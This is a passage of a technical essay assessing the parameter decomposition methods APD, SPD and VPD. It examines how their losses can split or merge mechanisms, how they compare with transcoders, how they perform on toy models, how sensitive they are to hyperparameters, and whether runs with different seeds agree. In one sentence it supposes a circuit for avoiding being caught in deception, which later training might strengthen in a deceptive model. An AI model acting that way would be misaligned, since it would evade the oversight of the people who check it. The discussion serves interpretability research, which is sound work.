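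To explain a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues run a separate optimisation that keeps only the subcomponents involved in it. Because this optimisation uses just one prompt, an adversary could tune its masks to that prompt's noise. They therefore let the adversary control only the subcomponents that the original decomposition marked as at least partly important for that prompt, and give the others random masks. This is a reasonable way to avoid fitting noise, but the resulting circuit has passed a weaker test than the decomposition it came from.

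One suggestion is for a future method to replace the single importance value with a scale that shows how accurate the reconstruction must be before a subcomponent becomes necessary. Researchers would still have to choose between a short, approximate explanation and a longer, more accurate one, but the choice would be visible.

Cao and colleagues train components to reproduce the output of one weight matrix and tie them to features in the activations. They tried adding VPD's ablation losses, found "mixed or negative effects", and left them out. Their result suggests that finding useful components doesn't require the ablation test, but it doesn't show that the components avoid splitting. One of their quality measures rewards components for being active on different tokens, and splitting a general component into narrow ones that never activate together could improve that score.

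### Transcoders on the same language model

Transcoders also leave some reconstruction error, which gives a baseline for judging VPD's. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their language model at once and measured how much the loss rose. With each method's usual training objective, the loss rose less with VPD than with per-layer or cross-layer transcoders at the same number of active units. This held when they adjusted for the two matrices in each MLP layer, and when they counted active parameters instead of units.

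However, the comparison measures the model's final output, which VPD trains on but transcoders usually don't. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's overall advantage disappeared. With 16 active latents per layer, the best per-layer transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

The transcoders did well only if the test matched their training. Some had trained on inputs that contained the errors of the transcoders in earlier layers, and others on clean inputs from the original model. A third group had trained with only one layer replaced at a time. The table gives the rise in loss for the per-layer transcoders and for VPD with every subcomponent of nonzero importance kept whole:

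| Method | Tested as trained | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern, and Bushnaq and colleagues report an overall deterioration of a factor of 3 to 20. They conclude that the transcoders learn both to imitate the MLP layers and to compensate for one another's errors. When those errors are missing, the compensation itself does harm.

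VPD's stability is an advantage for anyone who wants to study layers one at a time and then combine the results. It may be stable partly because its components are pieces of the original weights and use the original nonlinearities. But VPD's training also masks a random selection of matrices on each step, which covers situations similar to all three tests. Training transcoders with a random selection of layers replaced would help separate these explanations. If they became as stable as VPD, the variety of the training would matter more than decomposing weights.

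## Components that combine unrelated mechanisms

A decomposition could pass the ablation test perfectly and still contain components that each combine two unrelated mechanisms. The test can detect a copied mechanism because the copy is surplus, but merging two mechanisms leaves no surplus to detect. Merging even makes the test easier to pass, because a merged component is ablated only when neither of its mechanisms is needed.

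Two mechanisms, A and B, can fit into a single rank-one subcomponent if they share a reading or writing direction. If the network needs A on 40 tokens and B on 60 others, the minimality penalty totals 100 whether they are merged or separate. If the two sets of tokens instead overlap by 10, separate subcomponents still total 100, but a merged one totals 90. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, the minimality penalty therefore gives no reason to separate A from B. It favors merging them when the network sometimes needs both on the same token.

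### Ping pong superposition

Two mechanisms picked at random from a large network are unlikely to share exactly the same reading or writing direction. But a network that packs many circuits into few neurons may reuse the same directions constantly. Alex Gibson's post *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) describes a network designed to do this without error, provided exactly one circuit is active on each run. The design divides each layer into blocks of memory and is named after ping-pong buffers, a programming technique that alternates between two areas of memory.

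Bushnaq and colleagues use a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide. The circuits fall into groups of eight that either read from or write to exactly the same neurons. Because the eight matrices in a group share an input or output direction, their sum is also rank-one. VPD could therefore return eight subcomponents instead of 64.

If each circuit is active on 100 of 6,400 inputs, the two decompositions compare as follows:

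| Decomposition | Inputs that need each subcomponent | Total minimality penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 64 separate circuits | 100 | 6,400 |
| 8 merged groups | 800 | 6,400 |

The minimality penalty is the same, although each merged subcomponent contains the machinery for eight circuits and the network uses only one of them at a time. The inputs that activate a merged subcomponent fall into eight unrelated kinds.

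### Subcomponents with two jobs

Bushnaq and colleagues found subcomponents in some of their own decompositions that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activations pointed strongly along the subcomponent's reading direction and the other when they pointed strongly against it. The paper credits Sharkey with noticing this.

A subcomponent uvᵀ turns an activation vector a into (vᵀa)u, so it writes in the direction u when vᵀa is positive and −u when it is negative. Suppose mechanism A reads v_A and writes u, while mechanism B reads v_B and writes −u. Their sum is u(v_A − v_B)ᵀ, which has rank one, so one subcomponent can implement both. Later neurons can respond to u and ignore −u, or the reverse, so the two mechanisms need not interfere. The output along u has only two signs, which may be why the developers usually found two mechanisms in a subcomponent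 and not more.

A subcomponent can respond to both signs without merging unrelated mechanisms, though. In the main run, one subcomponent of the second layer's value matrix has the label "distinguishes function words (positive) and content words (negative)". Telling words like "the" and "of" apart from nouns and verbs could well be a single mechanism with two outcomes. The label is also weak evidence, because the language model that wrote it, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was shown up to 30 passages and told in its prompt that positive and negative activations can correspond to two distinct roles.

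A clearer case comes from a study of how the decomposed model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". One subcomponent in the first layer's MLP helps pass on the information that a princess is female. It is important for female names and text about women, but also in a range of other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. Bushnaq and colleagues write that it "appears to be polysemantic", meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Deleting it to study gender could therefore affect how the model handles those other contexts too.

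Intruder detection is one way to measure how common such units are. A language model is given several passages that activate a unit and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out. This should be easier if the activating passages have something in common. Random guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. When importances below 0.1 were ignored, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained with their usual loss, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output.

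This suggests that most subcomponents do not combine unrelated jobs. But a subcomponent that does one job 95 percent of the time would usually pass, because most of the sampled passages would show only that job. A good result on intruder detection is evidence against merging, but not against splitting, which could raise the score because a latent for commas alone activates on more similar passages than one for all punctuation.

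### The frequency penalty

VPD's frequency penalty is the developers' remedy for merging. For each subcomponent, let s be the sum of its importances over a batch, each raised to the same power p as in the minimality penalty. If every importance is 0 or 1, s is just the number of tokens that need the subcomponent. VPD adds up

s · log₂(1 + s)

over all subcomponents and divides by the number of tokens in the batch. The logarithm makes the penalty grow slightly faster than s, so one busy subcomponent adds more to the loss than two that share its work. Suppose that eight tokens need a subcomponent, and that VPD can divide it into equal parts so that each token needs only one of them:

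| Subcomponents | s for each | Minimality total | Frequency total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 25.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 18.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 12.7 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 8.0 |

For larger values of s, splitting a subcomponent into k equal parts lowers the frequency total by about log₂k for each token that needs it. In the ping pong example, with the 6,400 inputs treated as one batch, the total is about 61,700 for eight merged groups and 42,600 for 64 separate circuits, a difference of almost exactly 3 per input, which is log₂8.

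The reduction disappears for very rare subcomponents. A subcomponent needed for only one token in the batch adds 1 to the frequency total, and dividing it further cannot lower that. In the main run, the penalty therefore puts little pressure on subcomponents to become rarer than about one use per batch of 32,768 tokens, so batch size helps determine how fine a division the loss favours.

The frequency penalty does not separate every pair of mechanisms. Separating two mechanisms that sometimes occur together raises the minimality penalty, so it lowers the combined penalty only if the frequency penalty falls by more. For two mergeable mechanisms that the network needs on 1 percent of tokens each, separation lowers the combined penalty under the main run's coefficients only if fewer than about 16 percent of the tokens that need one also need the other.

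Bushnaq and colleagues motivate the logarithm with an argument about description length. Storing a subcomponent with a limited number of bits per weight introduces rounding errors, which do damage on every token that needs the subcomponent. If the damage from an error of size δ grows as δⁿ, a subcomponent needed twice as often takes 1/n more bits per weight to keep the total damage the same. The number of bits needed to describe the subcomponents in use, token by token, therefore includes a term proportional to s · log₂s.

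The argument explains why heavily used components take more precision to describe, but that is true whether a component is one general mechanism or two merged ones. The argument also leaves out the bits needed to name each component. In an efficient code, naming a component that the network needs on a fraction f of tokens takes about −log₂f bits. If the component is split into two that are each needed half as often, each name becomes one bit longer. VPD's loss has no term for names, so nothing offsets the reduction in the frequency penalty from splitting.

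Bushnaq and colleagues describe the rank limit and the frequency penalty as proxies for computational simplicity. They say that finding a general measure of the simplicity of a component's computation is still an open problem.

### Finding mechanisms or splitting them

The frequency penalty, which separates unrelated mechanisms, can also split a single mechanism. In the earlier example of a network that treats commas and question marks alike, neither the ablation test nor the minimality penalty discourages splitting the subcomponent that handles both marks. For a batch with four commas and four question marks, the split lowers the total frequency penalty from 25.4 to 18.6.

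The same reasoning applies to any component whose inputs lie in perpendicular directions. Suppose that the inputs fall into k groups, and let vᵢ be the part of the reading direction v that lies in group i's direction. Then

uvᵀ = uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ + … + uv_kᵀ

On an input from the first group, only uv₁ᵀ has a nonzero activation. The others contribute nothing under any mask, so the reconstruction losses and the minimality penalty stay the same, and the frequency penalty falls.

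The division is also possible when the groups' directions aren't perpendicular, as long as none of them is a linear combination of the others. Each part then reads along a direction perpendicular to all the other groups' directions. The more the groups' directions overlap, the longer these reading vectors have to be. For two groups whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, each vector is about 2.3 times as long as it would be without overlap, so it also amplifies whatever else the activations contain.

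That noise limits which divisions can lower the loss. In the main run, dividing a subcomponent into two equal parts lowers the frequency penalty by about 0.0001 for each token where it is needed, so the division lowers the total loss only if the two reconstruction losses together rise by less than about 0.0002 on those tokens. This condition favours divisions that barely change the output and rules out most others. A component also cannot divide this way if all its inputs share the one direction it reads.

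It is hard to say what distinguishes finding two mechanisms from splitting one. Most people would say that VPD has split one mechanism in the punctuation example and found eight mechanisms in each group of the ping pong network. But the loss depends only on the matrices, the inputs and the outputs under masking, and for a single weight matrix these can look the same in both cases.

Other parts of the network could provide better evidence. If the same later components respond to both halves' outputs, there is little reason to keep the halves apart. If each half works with a different set of components elsewhere, the halves probably belong to different mechanisms. VPD's loss does not include this comparison, and researchers would still have to decide how different the two sets must be.

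The flat number of alive subcomponents in the capacity sweep does not show whether subcomponents combine unrelated mechanisms either. In the ping pong network, VPD could consistently find eight subcomponents without a frequency penalty and 64 with one, whether 100 or 1,000 were available. Both counts would be flat, although the first decomposition is eight times as coarse.

All four runs in the sweep presumably used the same penalty coefficients as the main run. The developers warn that too low a frequency coefficient tends to produce fewer and more polysemantic subcomponents. The sweep shows that the count does not depend much on capacity, but the level of detail still depends partly on a coefficient that the researcher chooses.

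### Grouping subcomponents afterwards

After training, VPD can group subcomponents into larger parameter components that span several matrices. In principle, this step could repair a decomposition that is too fine. Bushnaq and colleagues use a description-length argument much like APD's. For a grouping with k components, the description length is

s₁(log₂k + αr₁) + s₂(log₂k + αr₂) + … + s_k(log₂k + αr_k)

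where sᵢ is now the number of tokens that need component i, and rᵢ is the number of rank-one pieces in it. A component counts as needed if any of its subcomponents has an importance above 0.01. As in APD, the first term covers naming a component and the second charges α per unit of rank, including pieces the current token does not need.

The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges groups two at a time. It selects each merger at random, with a strong weighting towards the few that shorten the description most. The randomness helps avoid early mergers that block better ones later. The algorithm continues until everything is in one group, then goes back to the point where further mergers stopped shortening the description.

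The setting α determines how often two subcomponents must occur together before merging them pays. If c is the probability that the network needs one of two equally common subcomponents when it needs the other, merging shortens the description when

α < (c / (1 − c)) · (log₂k / 2)

With 10,000 components, log₂k is about 13.3, which gives these thresholds:

| α | Share of uses that must coincide |
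|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 6.6 | 50% |
| 60 | 90% |

The choice of α thus determines how closely two subcomponents must be associated to count as one component. Bushnaq and colleagues say that their clustering "has not been carefully tuned" and that the components they report may not be the best grouping. They did not prioritize this because the subcomponents were usually interpretable by themselves and they rarely used clusters in their analyses.

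Better tuning would not undo the splitting described above. The comma and question-mark halves never occur on the same token, so c is 0 and the formula does not favor merging them at any positive α. Clustering also cannot split a merged subcomponent, because it only joins subcomponents together. The subcomponent involved in both gender and scientific contexts has to go into a single group, even if its two roles belong in different groups.

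The clustering itself can also merge unrelated subcomponents. Every merger reduces k and so shortens all the names slightly, which the formula for c leaves out. With 10,000 components and 205 in use per token, removing one component saves about 0.03 bits per token. At α = 1, merging two unrelated subcomponents that are never needed on the same token shortens the description if the network needs them on less than 3 percent of tokens in total. At α = 6.6, the limit is about 0.45 percent. This may affect many rare subcomponents, and checking what the clusters of rare subcomponents have in common would show how serious it is.

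Another limitation is that the algorithm compares importances only at the same position in the text. An attention head matches a query from the current position with keys from earlier ones, so a query subcomponent and its key subcomponent may be important at different positions. The algorithm could leave them separate even if neither is useful without the other.

### Mechanisms that are active on nearly every token

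All of these penalties separate mechanisms by the tokens on which the network needs them. When the developers announced VPD, one reader worried that the approach relies too heavily on components that matter on only a few tokens, and guessed that the most important circuits to understand are useful on many. For example, a circuit for avoiding being caught in a deception might be active fairly rarely on ordinary training text, but much more often after later training if that training produced a seriously deceptive model.

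Bushnaq replied that VPD can find components that matter almost everywhere, such as the pair of query and key subcomponents that help attention heads find the previous token. He accepted that VPD would have trouble telling apart many circuits in the same layer if the network used all of them at every position of every prompt. But if the network sometimes used only some of them, he said, separating them should lower the training loss. He did not know whether training would in practice separate two circuits that are both active very often.

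A calculation shows how quickly the incentive shrinks. Suppose that two rank-one circuits read along perpendicular directions and write different information. Rotating the reading directions gives two mixed components with the same sum, and suppose that the network needs both of these whenever it needs either circuit. If it uses the circuits independently, separating them changes the main run's minimality and frequency penalties as follows:

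| Share of tokens that need each circuit | Reduction in loss per token |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00028 |
| 50% | 0.00089 |
| 90% | 0.00033 |
| 99% | 0.00004 |
| 100% | 0 |

At 100 percent, every such rotation gives the same penalties. Bushnaq's reply is therefore right about circuits like these. But the incentive at 99 percent is less than a twentieth of the incentive at 50 percent, so imperfect training could easily miss it.

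The previous-token pair shows that VPD can represent a mechanism that is nearly always active, but not that it can separate two such mechanisms. Two always-active mechanisms may well share a reading direction, since the activations often contain a component that barely changes from token to token. If they do, they can merge into one rank-one subcomponent. The network then needs one subcomponent per token instead of two, which lowers both penalties.

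The previous-token query subcomponent may combine two unrelated mechanisms. Removing it greatly reduces attention to recent tokens across several heads, while removing any other query subcomponent in the layer has no noticeable effect on this attention. But it also works with a second key subcomponent to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. This key is important on 16 percent of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. The network may have one general query that serves both purposes, or two query mechanisms that read the same nearly constant direction. VPD's penalties favour a single subcomponent in either case, so finding only one does not show which is true.

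## Recovery of known mechanisms in toy models and its dependence on hyperparameters

If a toy model is small enough, researchers can work out its mechanisms in advance and check a decomposition against them. They can't do this for a language model, because nobody knows its mechanisms. The developers tested both APD and SPD on such toy models. The results depended partly on hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the number of components and the weight on each loss term.

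### APD on three small networks

The first test used Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, in which each column of the matrix W is the direction that stores one feature. The network uses a column only when its feature is present, so Braun and colleagues treated each column as one mechanism. They tested five features in two dimensions and 40 features in ten. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to divide a matrix into rank-one parts, cannot recover all the mechanisms because it returns at most two parts in the first case and ten in the second.

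APD found a component for each column. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11 percent too short in the small model and 6 percent in the larger one. Braun and colleagues suspect that the norm penalty, which favours components of low rank, conflicted with the loss that trains the selected components to reproduce the output. They also found the small model very brittle. APD worked on it only after they calculated the attributions from the components being trained instead of from the original network, a change that did not help elsewhere. They attribute this to heavy interference between five features in two dimensions.

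The second network performs "compressed computation". It receives 100 features with values between −1 and 1 and must return x + ReLU(x) for each value x. It has only 50 neurons for these 100 functions, so most neurons must contribute to several. A fixed random matrix first maps the features to a vector of 1,000 numbers, which the neurons read from and write back to.

Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components because some always stopped being used during training. To compare the result with the network, they calculated each neuron's contribution to each function by multiplying how strongly the neuron reads the feature by how strongly it affects the matching output. For each of the 100 features, one component used much the same neurons as the network.

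They then removed half of the components at random. The error rose only slightly if they kept the components for the features that were present, but rose a great deal if they removed those too. However, some components also performed part of the computation for a second feature, and removing one of these caused a large error whenever that second feature was present. This problem was more common in a third network, which spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

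Getting these results often took extensive tuning, and they were especially sensitive to k, the average number of active components per input. If each of the 100 features is present on 1 percent of inputs, a batch of 256 inputs contains about 256 active features. At the earlier value of k = 1.28, APD activates about 328 components across the batch, roughly 70 more than the inputs need. Braun and colleagues attribute much of the shrinkage in the compressed-computation network to this kind of surplus, because training uses the extra components to spread one feature's computation over several of them. Setting k too high can therefore split what is a single mechanism in the network.

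Braun and colleagues had fewer such problems with larger toy models and hoped the problems would fade with scale. But greater depth made them worse. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD struggled with more than two layers and recovered the known mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings.

### SPD and the identity matrix

SPD did better on the same models. This table gives a direction score and a length score, both of which should be 1. The direction score is the mean max cosine similarity between the true columns of W and the closest components. The length score is the length of each matching component divided by the true length.

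| Network | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, identity matrix added | – | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, identity matrix added | – | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

In the smallest network, SPD could use 20 subcomponents but left 15 negligibly small. This count is a useful addition because neither score would detect surplus components that cancel one another.

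The last two rows bear most directly on splitting. In these networks, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, between the compression and the reconstruction. Sharkey uses a larger version of this layer as an example where a transcoder needs a million latents. The identity matrix should split into one rank-one piece per dimension, which means two in the small network and ten in the large one. SPD found that number, while APD did not recover the mechanisms.

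Splitting would have reduced the minimality penalty here. In the larger network, each of the 40 features is present on 5 percent of inputs, so a typical input contains two. With one narrow subcomponent per feature, such an input would need about two pieces of the identity matrix instead of ten. But 40 full-strength pieces in ten dimensions add up to far more than the identity matrix. The ablation test should prevent this kind of splitting, and SPD avoided it.

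These toy models have more features than dimensions, but the features occur independently of one another. No specific feature ever implies a general one, so none of the models could have shown absorption.

SPD also found one subcomponent per feature in each matrix leading into the neurons of the compressed-computation network, whether those neurons were in one, two or three layers. The three-layer version had 51 neurons and 102 features. The one-layer run had only 100 subcomponents per matrix, so SPD could not have found more. The deeper networks give better evidence, because SPD had 400 and 500 subcomponents available per matrix and still used about 100.

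In the two-layer network, the neuron contributions were slightly too large. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect the hyperparameter settings. For the three-layer network, they used larger importance networks, with 128 hidden neurons per subcomponent instead of 16. They say that SPD needed less tuning than APD, but they do not report how many settings they tried for each.

### A disputed answer in compressed computation

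APD and SPD split the matrix that leads out of the neurons differently. APD divided it into about 100 parts, roughly one per feature. SPD divided it into 50 subcomponents, the most its rank requires, and even an input with a single feature needed many of them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat the 50 as one component of rank 50, which returns the output of all the neurons at once.

"Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" says it was unclear beforehand which answer to expect, but suggests that SPD's is right and that a poorly chosen k led APD to the wrong one. A rough calculation supports this. If SPD's answer is correct, an input with one feature needs two components, one for reading the feature and one for the whole output matrix. With 100 features that are each present on 1 percent of inputs, the average is about 1.6 components per input. APD's k was 1.28, which was too low for it to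 return that answer.

Even so, the researchers used this network as a test with a known answer, and the APD paper treated its result as a success. The disagreement became apparent only because a second method gave a different result.

SPD's results may also depend partly on the shapes of the matrices. The first matrix reads from a vector of 1,000 numbers, where 100 random directions are almost certainly linearly independent. It can therefore be a sum of 100 rank-one parts that each respond to only one feature. This leaves no surplus for the ablation test to detect, and each feature needs one part instead of up to 50. The second matrix reads from only 50 neurons, so the directions that 100 parts read from cannot all be linearly independent.

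The loss would favour the same division of the first matrix even if the only step after it were linear. By the APD paper's argument about splitting, the whole matrix would then be a single mechanism. Here each feature uses its own combination of neurons, so 100 mechanisms is a reasonable description, but recovering them does not show that SPD can distinguish the two cases.

There is also some doubt about whether the network computes in superposition, which is supposed to depend on few features being present at once. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network depended on this sparsity less than expected, and chose the name "compressed computation" to keep the two ideas separate. The SPD paper refers readers to a 2025 post by Bhagat and colleagues, *Compressed computation is (probably) not computation in superposition*. If the title is right, success on this network is weaker evidence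 about language models that do compute in superposition.

### Too strong a minimality penalty

The compressed-computation network also produced the clearest published case of splitting in a parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the one-layer version with several weights on the minimality penalty and, for each weight, plotted the importance of every subcomponent when a single feature was present with strength 0.75.

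When the weight was too low, a single feature made several subcomponents of the first matrix important. At the chosen weight of 0.00001, each feature had one subcomponent in the first matrix, and SPD found the expected 50 in the second. When the weight was too high, the second matrix split into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one per feature, many of which had small importances for other features. The main importances fell far below 1, and the reconstruction losses were high.

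In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues trace most of this to a detail of the code, although it resembles splitting in a sparse autoencoder.

A hard sigmoid converts each subcomponent's raw score into an importance between 0 and 1. When the score is below 0, small changes to it don't affect the importance, so there is no gradient to bring the subcomponent back during training. SPD avoided this with a leaky hard sigmoid, which multiplied negative scores by 0.01. A raw score of −10 gave an importance of −0.1, so the mask could fall anywhere between −0.1 and 1. A negative mask reverses a subcomponent's effect instead of removing it.

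The developers had thought slightly negative masks were harmless, because a subcomponent with no influence on the output should not change it much when its mask falls just below zero. But the minimality penalty treated every negative score as zero, so training could push the masks down without increasing the penalty. At a raw score of −100, the mask would range from −1 to 1 and average 0 instead of one half. That might have let narrow subcomponents hide some of the interference that the random masks should expose. This explanation is a guess, since the VPD paper says only that negative masks led to instabilities.

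VPD keeps the masks between 0 and 1 and changes only the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the scores. When a score is below zero, a hundredth of the gradient still gets through, but only if it would raise the score. Bushnaq and colleagues report that with this correction the spurious splitting "largely disappears". They give no numbers or plots for the corrected runs.

The correction matters because the ablation test, as defined, never allows negative masks. The original runs therefore did not test the method its developers described, and they are weak evidence that the method itself causes splitting. But "largely" means that some splitting is still unexplained, and the loss is a reason to expect problems at high weights even if the code is correct.

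At a weight of 0.00001, using all 50 subcomponents of the second matrix adds 0.0005 to the loss. If one feature is present with strength 0.75, removing the matrix's whole contribution would change one of the 100 outputs by about 0.75, a mean squared error of about 0.0056. The penalty would match this error if the weight were about 11 times higher. For a feature of strength 0.2, the error is only about 0.0004, so the penalty already exceeds it at the weight the developers chose. This calculation counts only one reconstruction loss and ignores partial removal, but it shows how a strong penalty can give an accurate decomposition a higher loss than an inaccurate one. A strong penalty also favors narrow subcomponents, because an input with one feature would need one of them instead of 50.

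An experimenter could separate the two causes by calculating the full loss of the split decomposition and the 50-piece one at the same weight, with all masks kept between 0 and 1. If the split version has the lower loss, the objective favours splitting. If it has the higher loss, training failed to reach the better solution. Repeating the comparison at several weights would show at which weights the objective favours splitting.

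Implementation details can also make a method look better than it is. For instance, a gradient that is slow to revive unused subcomponents would help keep the number in use low even if the loss favoured using more. The same comparison of losses would therefore be useful for good results as well as bad ones.

### An induction circuit and two facts in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith extended SPD to transformers. They first changed the importance function. The original function processes each position separately, so it can give the same importance to two occurrences of a word even if only one matters. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" is probably more useful for predicting what follows. They added a small attention layer that lets the function compare positions. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, this slowed training from nine steps per second to six.

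The method was tested on a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs, trained on an induction task. Each sequence had 64 tokens, with a special token at a random place and again at the end. The model had to predict the token that had followed the special token's first occurrence.

The task can be solved in only one way. In the first layer, the position after the special token must attend to the previous position and store which token was there. In the second layer, the final position must attend to that position and copy its token. SPD had 100 subcomponents available for each of the six query, key and value matrices. It used 11 for the second layer's value matrix and one for each of the other five. These subcomponents were important almost entirely at the positions where the circuit should need them.

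Christensen and Smith also concluded that the first layer's key matrix matches each token with the position after it. When they withheld positional information from the query, attention to the first special token fell from 1.0 to about 0.09, as this explanation predicts. They also found that SPD needed fewer parts to match the model's output than a procedure that removes the least useful parts of each matrix's singular value decomposition one at a time.

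The known circuit specifies which positions should attend to each other, but not how to divide the second value matrix, which has to carry the identity of any of 128 possible tokens through a model only 16 numbers wide. SPD used an average of about five of the 11 subcomponents for each copied token. A single mechanism of rank 11 would have needed all 11 for each token, and a fully split one would have needed just one. Choosing five out of 11 gives 462 combinations, so the subcomponents could act as a code in which each helps to identify many tokens. This test doesn't show whether the network itself uses such a code or the penalties created it.

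For GPT-2 small, Christensen and Smith used two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and found 96 active subcomponents. In the first layer's MLP, one subcomponent was specific to part of "Kobe", one to "Bryant" and one to "Woods". Removing these directions from the original weights made the right sport less likely. For Bryant, removing both had the largest effect. Christensen and Smith suggest that "Kobe" alone is strongly linked to basketball, while "Tiger" usually isn't a name.

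The edit worked in only one direction. When prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still output "Tiger Woods". Christensen and Smith also tested the suppression on 100 other statements to check that it did not merely fit their two examples.

These results show that SPD can find directions that matter for a particular fact, but they provide little evidence about splitting. The whole dataset was two sentences, so one would expect components specific to one sentence from either a good decomposition or a lookup table. The GPT-2 run also used an importance function without the new attention layer, so it did not test that layer on a real language model. Christensen and Smith call their evaluation qualitative and task-specific, and note that the true mechanisms are hard to establish even for toy transformers. They also used a leaky hard sigmoid, so negative masks may have affected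 their runs.

### Tuning VPD

VPD has more settings than SPD. Bushnaq and colleagues say that three usually need the most tuning for a new model: the weight on the minimality penalty, the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the adversary's learning rate.

The minimality weight is typically among the most sensitive hyperparameters. The decomposition collapses and reconstructs the output poorly if the weight is too high, and needs too many subcomponents for each input if it is too low. The recommendation is to leave the schedule for the exponent p alone and adjust only the weight. The frequency penalty can start at about half the minimality weight. Raising the penalty also increases the overall pressure for sparsity, so the minimality weight may have to come down.

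The adversary has to be strong enough to find real flaws but use little enough compute to run at every training step. For evaluation, a rough rule is to keep the number of search steps multiplied by the learning rate at about 2, for example 20 steps at a rate of 0.1. Larger and especially deeper models may need more steps. The penalty on the delta component needs much less careful tuning. One can raise it tenfold at a time until the subcomponents reproduce the model almost perfectly when all are kept whole.

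Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing the number of subcomponents by doing a trial run with too many, then ranking them by average importance on a logarithmic scale. There is usually a sharp drop between the subcomponents in use and the rest, which shows roughly how many the next run needs. The size of the importance network is less well explored, but they usually give it between half and twice as many layers as the target model.

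Two measurements guide most of these choices: the reconstruction loss under a fresh adversarial search and the average number of subcomponents needed per token. That number should be far below the rank of the weight matrices. In the main run it was between eight and nine per matrix, while the rank of a matrix can be as high as 768. Early in training the number is misleadingly high because small importances have not yet fallen to zero, so the minimality loss better predicts its final value.

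Neither measurement detects a split like the one between commas and question marks, and absorption can improve the second measurement. A researcher who tunes VPD using only these measurements could therefore increase absorption without noticing.

### Settings for models without a known answer

Settings from one model can't simply be copied to another. This table shows the minimality weights from published runs:

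| Network | Method | Minimality weight | Exponent p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 0.003 | 1 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 0.0001 | 2 |
| Compressed computation, 1 or 2 layers | SPD | 0.00001 | 2 |
| Compressed computation, 3 layers | SPD | 0.000005 | 2 |
| Induction transformer | SPD | 0.02 | 0.9 falling to 0.1 |
| GPT-2 small, two sentences | SPD | 0.05 | 0.9 falling to 0.1 |
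| Four-layer language model | VPD | 0.0002 | 2 falling to 0.4 |

The weights differ by a factor of 600 among the first four rows alone. Much of this reflects differences in the scale of the losses, so the weights do not measure how strong the pressure for sparsity was. But nobody has published a formula for converting a weight that worked on one model into the right weight for another.

A procedure for finding the weight might still carry over. In the toy models, some signs of a bad weight were visible without knowing the true mechanisms. Too high a weight pushed the importances below 1 and raised the reconstruction losses. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore advise that at least some importances should reach 1 on most inputs, and that the difference in performance from the original model should be almost negligible. They also suggest estimating how much noise the idle mechanisms in superposition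 could cause, and keeping the reconstruction losses no larger than that.

These checks can rule out the worst settings, but they may leave several acceptable ones that give different levels of detail. In an ideal case, as the SPD paper notes in a footnote, any minimality weight above zero would make the desired decomposition the best one. That requires training without noise, perfect numerical precision and inactive mechanisms that have no effect on the output. Language models do not meet the last condition, so the weight determines which small effects count as important. For a toy model, a researcher can choose between the remaining settings by comparing their results with the known mechanisms.

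Losses that work on toy models have not always worked at a larger scale either, as Bushnaq and colleagues found with random masks.

A better test would use a language model that contains a mechanism known in advance. The SPD paper proposes two such tests. The first is to decompose the embedding matrix, where each token in the vocabulary should have its own mechanism. The main VPD run did not do this because it left out the embedding matrices. The second is to insert an identity matrix into a language model and see whether the method returns it as a single high-rank component. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. It would test for splitting among the features of real text, and repeating it with several minimality weights would show how wide the range of good settings is.

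## Whether different random seeds give the same components

When there are no known mechanisms to check against, researchers can at least repeat a decomposition with different random seeds and see whether the runs agree. Agreement would not prove the components right, since every run could make the same mistake. But if each run returns different components, anyone studying a component needs a reason to think it reflects the network and not just the run that produced it.

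### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one MLP layer of the language model Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and varied only the random starting values.

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose first used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in one run with exactly one in the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity between partners. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

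SAEs trained on Pythia with different random seeds shared only 42 percent of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 percent of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs.

The unshared latents were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations, and a language model could predict its activations well from that description. Its partner in the other run, at a similarity of 0.44, responded to punctuation marks. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair to show how different partners can be, so it is not typical, but it shows that a clear label does not mean a latent will reappear in another run.

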